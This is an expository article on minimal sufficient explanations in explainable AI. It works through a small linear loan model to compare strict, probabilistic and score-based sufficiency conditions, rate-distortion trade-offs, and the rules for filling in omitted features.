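# Minimal sufficient explanations: the smallest set of inputs that reproduces a model's decision, and how closely it must do so for different readers

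## What a minimal sufficient explanation is

A minimal sufficient explanation of a single output of a machine-learning model is a small set of inputs that, held at their actual values, is enough to produce the same or nearly the same output when the other inputs change or are removed. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan based on forty pieces of information. If a recent default and a lack of savings would have led to the refusal whatever the other thirty-eight were, those two facts are a sufficient explanation. The idea comes under explainable AI, the field that studies how to make the behaviour of such software understandable to the people who build it, check it or are affected by its decisions.

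A model here is a function that takes an input and returns an output, which may be a class (approve or refuse) or a number such as a star rating. The *instance* is the input being explained, such as one applicant, photograph, or review. A *feature* is one unit of the instance that can be kept or removed, such as a table entry, a word, or an image patch. A *sufficient set* is a set of features that, held at their values in the instance, keeps the model's output the same or close enough.

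In the strictest version nothing about the other features may matter at all. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition for a model f, an instance x and a set of features S roughly like this:

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x), for every possible input z.

The mixed input on the left takes the features in S from the instance and the rest from z. Looser versions require only that the predicted class stay the same with high probability, or that a score stay above some threshold. How much looseness to allow is a separate question. In every version, sufficiency is a property of the model, so wrong or unfair predictions have sufficient sets too.

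The whole input is always a sufficient set, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues remark in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), but it is useless as an explanation, so researchers look for small sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, start from the common view that people find small explanations easier to understand. That view is an assumption about readers that no theorem about models can establish.

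### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, work through a model with five yes-or-no features, each with a fixed weight. Their features have no meaning attached. For illustration, let the model decide on loans, approving an applicant when

5a + b − 3c + 2d − e ≥ 5,

where each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights, the threshold and applicant A come from Subercaseaux and colleagues; the loan labels and applicant B are inventions.

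| Feature | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: steady income | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| b: owns a car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c: recent default | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| d: savings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| e: second open loan | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 1 |
| Decision | | approved | refused |

For A, holding income, default and savings at their actual values gives a total of 7 + b − e, which is at least 6 whatever the values for the car and the second loan, so {a, c, d} is sufficient. It is also the smallest sufficient set, because every sufficient set for A must contain all three features. If A lost the steady income and nothing else changed, the total would be 1; with a recent default instead, it would be 3, and without savings, 4. Each of those totals means a refusal, so a set that leaves any of the three features free cannot guarantee approval.

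To guarantee B's refusal, the held features must keep the total under 5 even when all the free features take their most favourable values. The highest total any applicant can reach is 8, with a steady income, a car, savings, no default and no second loan. B's default lowers that maximum by 3, the lack of savings by 2, the lack of a car by 1 and the second loan by 1. B's steady income doesn't lower it, since it is already the favourable value. Totals are whole numbers, so a set of held features guarantees the refusal exactly when it lowers the maximum by at least 4.

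| Features held at B's values | Highest total still possible | Refusal guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | 5 | no |
| {c, d} | 3 | yes |
| {b, c} | 4 | yes |
| {c, e} | 4 | yes |
| {b, d} | 5 | no |
| {d, e} | 5 | no |
| {b, e} | 6 | no |
| {b, d, e} | 4 | yes |

The default alone is one point short of a refusal, so adding the missing savings, the missing car or the second loan is enough. Without the default, the other three adverse facts subtract 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, which is exactly enough, so all three are needed. Adding the steady income to any of these sets does not change the decision. B's refusal therefore has four sufficient sets from which no fact can be removed: {c, d}, {b, c}, {c, e} and {b, d, e}.

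### Subset-minimal and minimum

"Minimal" has two meanings in this literature. A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if removing any one or more of its features makes it insufficient. It is *minimum*, which Bassan and colleagues call "cardinally-minimal", if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Every minimum set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set may not be minimum. Of B's four sets, {c, d}, {b, c} and {c, e} are minimum, with two features each. The fourth, {b, d, e}, is subset-minimal but not minimum because it has three.

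Removing features one at a time can easily lead to the larger set. If we start with all five of B's features and remove the default first, the remaining four still guarantee the refusal. We can then remove the income, which leaves {b, d, e}, but we can't reach a sufficient set of two by removing anything more. Ignatiev and colleagues need one logical check per feature to find a subset-minimal set, while the number of checks needed to find a minimum one can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of features. Much of the work on "minimal" explanations therefore produces subset-minimal ones.

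A single decision by a classifier trained on real data can have many minimal sufficient sets. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model that treats each feature as separate evidence, to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their records on 16 key votes. It reached 91.0% accuracy. For one correctly classified Republican, they found 30 subset-minimal sufficient sets. The two shortest had nine votes each. One of these consisted of five no votes and four yes votes, including votes on a freeze of physicians' fees and on aid to El Salvador. Across all the decisions the classifier could make, the sets ranged from nine to thirteen votes. Even the smallest sets therefore contain more than half the input, which makes them poor summaries, and results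 like this are one reason to loosen the strict definition.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single subset-minimal sufficient set. By that rule, A got the loan because of a steady income, savings and no recent default. The word does not apply to B's refusal, which has four such sets. "You have a recent default and no savings" is a correct explanation of the refusal, but an applicant who sees only that pair will not learn that the refusal would have stood without the default.

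### Importance scores and counterfactuals

Many better-known explanation methods give every feature an importance score, usually so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the instance and its output on some neutral baseline. A sufficient set only includes or excludes each feature, without scoring or ranking it. Holding the included features fixed is enough to keep the model's output the same.

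*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows how far feature scores and minimal sufficient sets can differ, even on a toy model of film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good"; if not, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; if not, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film both good and nice gets 0.7. Shapley values, a scoring rule from game theory that averages what a feature adds over all combinations of the others, give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. The minimal sufficient set is "nice" alone. The scores don't show that "nice" was enough to produce 0.7, and the set omits the fact that "good" would have produced 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues regard both as correct explanations of the same prediction and suggest that a reader may learn more from having both.

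A sufficient set identifies inputs that would keep the decision in place, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would flip it. For applicant A, the sufficient set is {a, c, d}, and changing any one of the three is enough to turn the approval into a refusal.

B shows the difference less clearly, because the two kinds of explanation pick out the same features. Holding the default and the lack of savings fixed keeps the refusal in place, and reversing both raises B's total to 6, so the loan is approved. The same is true of B's other three sets, but this is a coincidence of these particular weights. An applicant who wants to know what to change still needs the counterfactual, while someone checking what settled the refusal needs the sufficient set.

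### Origins and names

The earliest precursor of the sufficient set is the prime implicant of Boolean logic, which W. V. Quine used in the 1950s in a method for simplifying logical formulas. An implicant of a yes-or-no function is a combination of values that guarantees a yes, and it is prime when no smaller part of it would do so. In the loan model, "no steady income" is a prime implicant of refusal, since the other four features can contribute at most 3. It cannot explain B's refusal, though, because B has a steady income; as Darwiche and Hirth stress, an explanation must also be true of the instance. A second line of work began in text classification, where some researchers had asked people to mark the passages that justified a label and used these rationales as extra training data. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) instead trained a model to extract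 its own rationales, short pieces of text that suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for a beer's five-star rating on looks. Between 2018 and 2019 the smallest sufficient set became a general method of explanation. Shih and colleagues computed prime implicants for Bayesian network classifiers, and described the contemporary method Anchors as a probabilistic extension of the idea. Ignatiev and colleagues covered any model that can be written as constraints for a logical solver, including neural networks. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found "sufficient input subsets" by querying the model with parts of the input masked, which removed the need to see inside it.

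Because of these separate beginnings, much the same idea has several names. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) uses "PI-explanation" (PI for prime implicant), "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" for one notion, a subset-minimal set of features that fixes the prediction for every permitted value of the other features. But Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as subset-minimal, whereas Subercaseaux and colleagues apply the term to any sufficient set and state minimality separately. Under the broader usage, all five features of B's application together are a sufficient reason for the refusal.

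## Deciding what must be preserved, and how closely

Under the strict definition, a set of features is sufficient only if the output stays the same for every *completion*, meaning every way of filling in the remaining features. If a single completion changes the output, the set needs another feature, even if nobody would ever submit that input. Bassan and colleagues note that critics often find this condition far too strict, which has led researchers to weaker ones. Anyone who weakens it has to decide which part of the output must be preserved and how closely.

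The table lists the main conditions. In it, f is the class the model returns, and g is the numerical score the class is based on.

| What must survive | Condition on the set S | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| The class, always | f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z | claims that allow no exceptions |
| The class, usually | Pr[f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)] ≥ δ for random z | decisions where a few exceptions do no harm |
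| A high enough score | g(x on S, neutral values elsewhere) ≥ τ | decisions made by a cut-off on a score |
| The score, on average | average of g(x on S, z elsewhere) within ε of g(x) | outputs whose exact value matters |
| Most of the confidence | g(x on S, blanks elsewhere) ≥ 0.9 × g(x) | comparisons across many inputs |

### Keeping the class

A bank that says "nothing else in your application could have changed this" needs the first condition. Under the second, it can say only that "very little" else could have. A set that meets the second condition is called *delta-sufficient*. Setting δ = 1 gives the strict definition, provided that every completion has some chance of being drawn. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses the term "δ-relevant set" instead, and *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) mentions that the probability itself is often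 called "precision".

If a set of facts is 0.95-sufficient for a refusal, then 95% of random applications that share those facts would also be refused. The distribution these applications are drawn from must be stated, and choosing it raises separate difficulties. For now, each free feature is yes or no with equal probability.

### Keeping the score

Carter and colleagues replace the features outside S with their average values, run the model once on the result, and accept S if the model's score still reaches a cut-off τ. For a classifier, they suggest setting τ by weighing false alarms against missed cases.

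In the loan model, suppose that half of all applicants have each feature, so that every average is ½, and take the total as the score with τ = 5. Holding only applicant A's steady income gives 4.5, just short of τ. Adding the clean record raises the score to 6, and adding the savings instead raises it to 5.5, so {a, c} and {a, d} both pass. But a single run on average values doesn't show how much the score varies across real completions. The model approves only five of the eight possible applicants who share A's income and savings.

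For applicant B, the same method gives no explanation. An applicant with average values has a total of 2, which already means a refusal, so the model would refuse without using any of B's values. Carter and colleagues return no set in such cases, because it is hard to say which part of an input is responsible for a decision that most inputs would get anyway. This choice is reasonable for rare events but awkward for a lender, since refusals are the decisions that people ask about.

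Where the exact output matters, as with a price or a dose, an output that is too high is as bad as one that is too low. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set ε-sufficient if the average output over random completions lies within ε of the original output. Errors above and below the original can cancel out in that average, as they do for A's loan. With {a, c} held, the average total is 6, the same as A's own, so the set passes even with ε = 0, although individual totals run from 4 to 8 and a total of 4 means refusal. Adding the savings guarantees approval but moves the average to 7, so the longer set does worse by this measure. The same paper defines a stronger condition, calling a set "super-sufficient" if it stays within ε whatever further features are added. {a, c} fails that test for any ε below 1.

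The last row of the table comes from image classification. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each image into 49 patches and blanked or blurred the patches outside the set. They accepted a set if the network's confidence in its class stayed at or above 90% of its confidence on the full image. About 80% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had such a set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image. The rest needed 11 to 49 patches.

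A fixed share is convenient for a survey like this one because nobody has to choose a cut-off for each image, but it is less convenient for a single decision. If the network was only 30% confident, a set that keeps 27% passes, even though another class may now score higher. If the network was 99% confident, the set has to keep 89%, far more than is needed to keep the same decision.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, compare the two families. The probability of the same decision treats a score barely over the cut-off and a score of 0.99 alike. They think this loses too much, because doctors care about the odds of cancer as well as the yes or no. They therefore look for the set of at most k features with the highest average score. If a set makes the model more confident than it was on the full input, this counts as an improvement under their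 measure but as an error under the ε condition.

They also prove a link between the two measures. Let T be the cut-off and U the highest score that any completion can reach. Then

probability of the same decision ≥ (average score − T) / (U − T).

The bound holds because completions that fail score below T and the others score at most U, so the average cannot be high unless most completions pass. An average of 0.9, with a cut-off of 0.5 and a maximum of 1, guarantees a probability of at least 0.8. The bound can be loose, though. For A's set {a, c}, with an average of 6, a cut-off of 5 and a maximum of 8, it gives ⅓, while the true probability is ⅞.

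### Applicant A, from no features to certainty

The ⅞ comes from one row of a table that Subercaseaux and colleagues give for this model. There are only 32 possible applicants, so we can check each row by counting.

| Features held at A's values | Approved, among applicants who share them | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 of 32 | 1/4 |
| {a}: steady income | 8 of 16 | 1/2 |
| {a, c}: and no recent default | 7 of 8 | 7/8 |
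| {a, c, d}: and savings | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Nobody without a steady income can reach 5 points, so holding income fixed removes half of the applicants and none of the approvals. Holding the clean record fixed then removes half of the remaining applicants and only one approval. The third feature is there to exclude the one exception left in the third row, an applicant with no car, no savings and a second loan, who totals 4 points.

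Each row shows the set of its size with the highest fidelity, so the table shows how fidelity trades off against brevity. The next-best pair, {a, d}, reaches only 5/8. Fidelity rises by 1/4 with the first fact, 3/8 with the second and 1/8 with the third, so the second fact adds the most.

Under the probabilistic definition, adding a true fact to an explanation can weaken it if the fact points the other way. If we hold A's income fixed and add that A has no car, the probability falls from 1/2 to 3/8, because the missing car counted against A. This can't happen under the strict definition, since a set that already guarantees the decision still guarantees it when features are added. The probabilistic definition also complicates subset-minimality. In general, a set may stop being delta-sufficient when any one feature is removed, yet still contain a smaller delta-sufficient set that can be reached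 only by removing several features at once. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that linear models, including this one, don't have this subset-minimality problem as long as the features are drawn independently.

B's curve starts much higher. The model refuses 24 of the 32 possible applicants, so the empty set is already 0.75-sufficient for a refusal. Holding only the default fixed raises the probability to 15/16, or about 94%, because only one of the 16 applicants with a default gets a loan. B has four subset-minimal explanations under the strict definition but two at δ = 0.9: the default by itself and {b, d, e}. Readers need to know the 75% starting point to interpret the 94%.

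### Where the curve jumps

With five features, requiring certainty instead of near-certainty adds about one feature to the explanation, but the difference can be far larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues consider a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000, the other 999 have weight 1 each, and all of them are 1 in the instance being explained. To guarantee a yes, a set must contain the first feature and at least 250 of the others, or 251 in all, because any feature left free might be 0.

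If we hold only the heavy feature and toss a fair coin for each of the others, about 500 of them will come up 1, twice the number needed. The Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a sum of independent tosses is to stray far from its average, puts the chance of fewer than 250 far below one in a million. The heavy feature alone is therefore at least 0.999999-sufficient, while an explanation that gives certainty needs at least 251 features. With no features held, the probability is about one half, because the light features cannot reach 1,250 alone. The curve therefore rises from about a half to almost 1 with the first feature and stays nearly flat until the 251st.

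One might suspect that this is a peculiarity of certainty, which has to cover even the most freakish completion. It isn't. Write MIN(δ) for the size of the smallest δ-sufficient set and d for the number of features. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any δ between 0 and 1, any ε > 0 with δ + ε ≤ 1, and any γ > 0, there are linear models and instances for which

MIN(δ + ε) / MIN(δ) = Ω(d^(1/2 − γ)).

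Ω means that the ratio grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets, which here grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. Going from 0.80 to 0.81 can therefore multiply the length of an explanation by a factor that increases with the number of features. The theorem proves that such models exist but does not show how common they are.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for trained models. They used decision forests, which combine many decision trees, on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, cut down to 11 features so they could find the smallest strict explanations by brute force. Those needed 4.3 features on average, or 39% of the input. Wang and colleagues' own sets kept the decision with an average probability of 0.88 with one feature, 0.95 with two, 0.98 with three and 0.99 with four. The probability rises gradually, with a smaller gain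 from each added feature, and accepting 0.95 instead of certainty shortens the explanation by about two features. They expect a larger reduction with more features or more complex models. Results also varied considerably around these averages. With one feature the standard deviation was 0.19, so a single feature was enough to determine the decision for some people but had little effect on how certain it was for others.

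Insisting on an exact δ makes little sense if a tiny change in it can alter the explanation's length so much. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who wants a 0.95-sufficient explanation of a refusal and would hardly object to one that holds for 94.9997% of applicants. They assume, without testing this on readers, that people mind extra length more than a tiny loss of probability. They therefore relax the target to a *(δ, ε)-min-SR* (SR for sufficient reason), which is a minimum δ\*-sufficient set for some δ\* between δ − ε and δ + ε.

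The interval can sit below or above the target level. If the target is 0.95 with a permitted slack of 0.02, a customer who wants a short explanation can ask for δ\* between 0.93 and 0.95, and will get a set no larger than the smallest 0.95-sufficient one. The bank may instead ask for δ\* between 0.95 and 0.97, because a promise of 0.95 that turns out to be 0.93 could mislead the customer and bring legal trouble.

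The relaxation does not guarantee the smaller set when a slight change in the threshold changes the size of the explanation. Suppose someone wants an explanation for A at 0.88 and allows anything down to 0.87. The two-feature set reaches 0.875, so both {a, c} and {a, c, d} are correct answers to the relaxed problem. The main benefit of the relaxation is that it makes an efficient algorithm possible for linear models. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar relaxation, requiring only that a method tell sets with probability at least δ from sets with probability at most δ − γ, for some fixed gap γ. Sampling can easily do that, and it struggles only with the sets in between, which few users would care about.

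### Size against expected error

Wäldchen and colleagues call the tension between δ and the size of the set a "rate-distortion" trade-off. The phrase comes from information theory, where it describes lossy compression: the fewer bits a file keeps, the worse the reconstructed picture or sound. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, take the comparison literally. The kept features are the compressed description of the input, their number is the rate, and the distortion is the expected squared error in the model's score when random values fill the rest:

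D(S) = average of ½ (g(x) − g(x on S, z elsewhere))²

R(ε) = the smallest number of features in any S with D(S) ≤ ε.

R(ε) is the brevity-fidelity curve with error in place of probability. For a model that outputs only 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when the class changes and 0 otherwise, so D(S) is half the probability of a change. A set S is therefore δ-sufficient exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. A's four rows have distortions of 3/8, 1/4, 1/16 and 0.

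For numerical outputs, squaring the errors fixes the problem with the plain average, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. The distortion is then half the squared gap between the average output and the original, plus half the variance. Measured on A's total, {a, c} has no gap and a variance of 1.5, which gives a distortion of 0.75. Adding the savings raises the gap to 1 and cuts the variance to 0.5, which also gives 0.75. Only the longer set guarantees the loan, so a reader who cares about the approval should measure distortion on the approval instead of the total.

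Finding R(ε) exactly is hard for neural networks, so Macdonald and colleagues solve a softer problem. Each feature gets a relevance between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its actual value is mixed with noise, and the method minimises

D(s) + λ × (sum of the relevances).

λ is a penalty on each feature included, so raising it makes explanations shorter but less faithful. Applied to whole features and A's yes-or-no decision, a penalty below 1/16 selects {a, c, d}, one between 1/16 and 5/32 selects {a, c}, and a higher one selects nothing. No penalty selects the income alone, because the second feature reduces the error by more than the first, so whenever the first reduces the error enough to justify its penalty, the second does too. A penalty can therefore miss points on the curve, while a limit on the number of features finds the best set of every size. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*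 (2022) presents the method in the second form, fixing the number of features and minimizing the distortion.

Macdonald and colleagues tuned λ, which controls how brief the explanations are, on one image from each dataset. They chose 0.5 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.05 for the colour photographs of STL-10. To evaluate the method across the full range of explanation sizes, they started from a random image, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and recorded how quickly the distortion fell. They compared their method with seven others, including the widely used feature-scoring methods LIME and SHAP, on 50 test images from each dataset. On the digits, its distortion fell fastest. On the photographs, it fell fastest while few pixels were in place, but other methods had lower distortion once more were restored. They had expected this because their method was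 designed to find sparse explanations. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) later extended the approach to audio and to simulations of urban environments.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The photographs show why comparing methods at one length can mislead, since the best method at a hundred pixels may not be the best at ten thousand. In their survey *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) recommend judging explanation methods along the whole curve from the most understandable description to the most complete one, rather than at a single point. Completeness here means accuracy that lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. This is broader than closeness on one instance, but the advice still applies. They also recommend this on ethical grounds, because they think it is wrong to win users' trust with a simplified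 description whose limits those users cannot understand.

Single-number summaries have the same problem. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) propose "effective complexity" in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. It is the number of features, taken in order of importance, that must be held fixed to keep the expected loss below a tolerance ε. This number is useful, but it can change greatly with ε, as in the 1,000-feature model.

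A person who has to show one explanation must still pick one point on the curve, and seeing the curve helps them choose. Drawing it takes little computation, because the search that Wang and colleagues use builds sets one feature at a time and can record the best guarantee at each size. They note that a good threshold is not always easy to choose in advance, so they prefer to fix the number of features.

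Once the curve is drawn, the natural place to stop is just after a steep step. For the 1,000-feature model, that is clearly one feature. For A it is two, if one exception in eight is acceptable. A lender who has to defend the approval without exceptions would also include the savings, which makes the explanation one line longer. Many curves, like the one for the census data, will have no clear step, and then the choice depends on how serious an exception would be for the reader.

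Whatever the choice, the value should appear next to the set, along with the value for no features at all. For B, a short explanation that doesn't imply a guarantee might be: "You have a recent default. Of the possible applicants with one, 15 in 16 would be refused, compared with 3 in 4 of all possible applicants."

For larger models the probability has to be estimated by sampling, and the sample size can be calculated beforehand. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Subercaseaux and colleagues use, an estimate from ln(2/γ) / (2t²) random completions lies within t of the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. Regardless of the number of features, an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs of the model, and one within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500.

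A report should give the probability measured for the finished set, which may differ from the one requested. Wang and colleagues ran Anchors on images of handwritten 3s and 5s and requested a probability of 0.95. They then tested each resulting set on 10,000 samples from a learned model of the data. The average over 50 images was 0.66. Their own sets of the same sizes averaged 0.86, and ten pixels were enough for 0.99. Some of the shortfall may arise because the two methods filled in the pixels outside the set differently. Anchors estimated its probabilities on its own perturbed copies of each image, while Wang and colleagues used samples from their model.

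## Deciding what replaces the inputs left out

The loan model needs five values to return a total, and an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. To test whether a few features are sufficient, we have to fill in values for the others. The *replacement rule* determines those values, and a set that is sufficient under one rule may be insufficient under another.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the rules into three families. The first fills the free features with fixed values, the second draws their values at random, and the third requires the prediction to stay the same for every value in some range. To compare the rules on the loan model, we assume from here on that half of all applicants have a steady income, half own a car and half have savings, but only 10% have a recent default and 10% have a second open loan.

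### Fixed values and deletion

Filling each free feature with its average takes one run of the model per set tested. Applicant A's steady income plus four averages gives 5 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 1 − 0.1 = 6.1 points, so {a} passes. This method typically errs because the averages may form an input that never occurs, such as an applicant with a tenth of a default, and the model's output for it can differ from its outputs for real inputs.

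Filling with zeros or blanks takes just as little computation, but zero is seldom neutral. In the loan model it means "no" to every question, which counts against an applicant on income and in their favour on defaults. A's income alone then gives exactly 5 points and passes, because a zero for defaults means a clean record.

Deleting a feature also takes one run, but it works only for models that accept inputs of varying length. (Dropping a term from a weighted sum is the same as setting it to zero.) In text, deletion can put words side by side that were apart in the original. If we keep only "not" and "good" from "not cheap but very good", the model receives "not good".

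Carter and colleagues chose averages over random draws because draws take more computation and can give a different explanation each time. For a linear model, the two rules change the score by the same amount on average. They tested whether this holds for a neural network that predicts aroma ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from beer reviews. They replaced one randomly chosen word at a time, 10,000 times. The average change was about −0.0007 under both rules, with a standard deviation of 0.013 for the average word vector and 0.018 for a randomly drawn word. The predictions shifted more when the word was deleted or replaced with either a vector of zeros or the symbol used to pad short reviews.

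This is good evidence about masking one word but weaker evidence about sufficient sets, because the median set they found for aroma contained 3.9% of the review's words, leaving about 96% masked at once.

### Random draws

The simplest random rule draws each free feature from its own distribution, independently of the rest. Consider A's steady income alone. It contributes exactly 5 points, so the model approves whenever the other four facts add up to zero or more. Without a default, they fall below zero only for someone with a second loan, no car and no savings. With a default, they reach zero only for someone with a car, savings and no second loan. The probability of approval is therefore

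P(no default) × [1 − P(second loan, no car, no savings)] + P(default) × P(car, savings, no second loan).

With every feature at 50%, this is

0.5 × (1 − 0.125) + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375 + 0.0625 = 0.50.

With defaults and second loans at 10%, it is

0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.8775 + 0.0225 = 0.90.

The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations, but at δ = 0.9, A's shortest explanation shrinks from three facts to one. Applicant B's gets longer because holding B's default fixed no longer quite meets the target. The probability of refusal falls from 15/16 under even odds to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8875, so B needs a second fact. A lender who could choose the distribution freely could make many explanations look stronger than they are.

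Estimating such a probability takes hundreds or thousands of runs per set. Randomness can also make the search harder. For a decision tree, subset-minimal sets are easy to find if the guarantee must be certain. But *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no efficient algorithm finds them for δ below 1 unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Independent draws also produce unlikely combinations, because real features depend on each other. Suppose 4% of applicants with a steady income have a recent default, compared with 16% of applicants without a steady income, so the overall rate is still 10%. Independent draws use the 10% rate and still give A's income 0.90. Draws *conditional* on the kept features use the 4% rate and give 0.96 × 0.975 + 0.04 × 0.225 = 0.945.

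Conditional draws require someone to build and check a model of how the features vary together. They can also credit a feature that the decision model ignores. Suppose a sixth question, "is your salary paid into this bank?", has a weight of zero, and the answer is yes for exactly those applicants who have a steady income. Under conditional draws with the other features independent, holding that answer fixed raises the probability of approval from 0.45 to 0.90. Under independent draws it has no effect. Conditional draws therefore suit a reader who wants to know what the kept facts imply about real applicants, while independent draws suit one who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

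### Every value, or every nearby value

The strict rule needs no distribution, but it produces longer sets and requires a proof instead of a few runs. A milder version, which Bassan and colleagues call "robust", covers only the inputs within a small distance of the instance. For a photograph, it might let every pixel outside the set get slightly lighter or darker. The typical error is to apply the guarantee to larger changes, which it does not cover. If at most one of B's answers may change, the empty set is sufficient, because no single change would get B the loan.

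They also compare how hard it is to find a minimum set for a neural network built from ReLU units, a standard component. With fixed values the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Checking one set takes a single run of the network, but there can be too many sets to check. With every nearby value or with random draws, even checking one set can be hard. Finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for every nearby value and NPᴾᴾ-hard for random draws, and both classes are widely believed to be harder than NP.

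The table gives the smallest sets for both applicants, with δ = 0.9 for the two random rules.

| Replacement rule | Smallest set for A's approval | Smallest set for B's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | {a} | empty |
| Zero, or deletion | {a} | empty |
| Independent draws | {a}, at 0.90 | {c, d}, {b, c} or {c, e}, at 1 |
| Conditional draws | {a}, at 0.945 | {c}, at 0.955 |
| Every possible value | {a, c, d} | {c, d}, {b, c} or {c, e} |
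| At most one answer changed | {a, c, d} | empty |

### Inputs unlike the training data

The objection to most replacement rules is that they test the model on inputs outside its training distribution, where its output may have little to do with what it learned. For example, image classifiers are rarely trained on photographs with most of the picture blacked out.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for a single trained model, there is no ambiguity about why masking an input lowers the model's confidence, because the features were replaced and the prediction changed. Earlier critics had said that one can't tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the masked input is responsible. Hase and colleagues object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what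 the model learned from data, and masking can undermine that expectation. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains it by replacing each word with a special mask symbol. The explanation then depends on the model's output for a symbol that never occurred in the sentiment training, and that output depends more on the starting weights and training settings than on the data.

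Their experiment removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from inputs to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They trained ten copies of each model per task and measured how far accuracy fell under five replacement rules, taking a smaller fall as a sign that the inputs were less foreign to the model. Accuracy fell least with the mask symbol and with an *attention mask*, which stops the network from using the removed positions. On the film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate when the removed words were replaced with zeros than with the mask symbol.

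In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which needs an unbroken grid of pixels. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. When the researchers ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly better than random selections would.

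The direction of the error depends on the class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant tissue, even though the tumour is still visible. If black patches replace the missing inputs, a sufficient set for "tumor" may need extra tissue to offset the patches, while a set for "healthy" may look sufficient because the patches favour that class. The zero rule creates a similar bias in loan decisions because it gives every applicant a clean record.

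A test on breast scans suggests that a poor replacement rule can also hide the difference between good and bad explanations. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed image patches in the order of importance that several explanation methods gave, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Lower scores are better. With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355. With an attention mask, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The leading method also changed with the rule, but the top two were so close that this may be noise. Because the study covers only one classifier, with 57% accuracy, the small gap between the best method and random order with black patches is the more useful finding.

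### Drawing realistic replacements

One reply is to fill the gaps only with values that plausibly go with the kept ones. Wang and colleagues do this with a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of weighted sums and products that represents the joint distribution of all the features. A small one for income and default is

½ × [income yes] × [default 4%] + ½ × [income no] × [default 16%].

If we hold the income at yes, the second product drops out and the probability of a default is 4%. If we hold no inputs fixed, the two products average to 10%. Larger circuits work the same way, and a computer can find the probability of any partial input in time proportional to the circuit's size.

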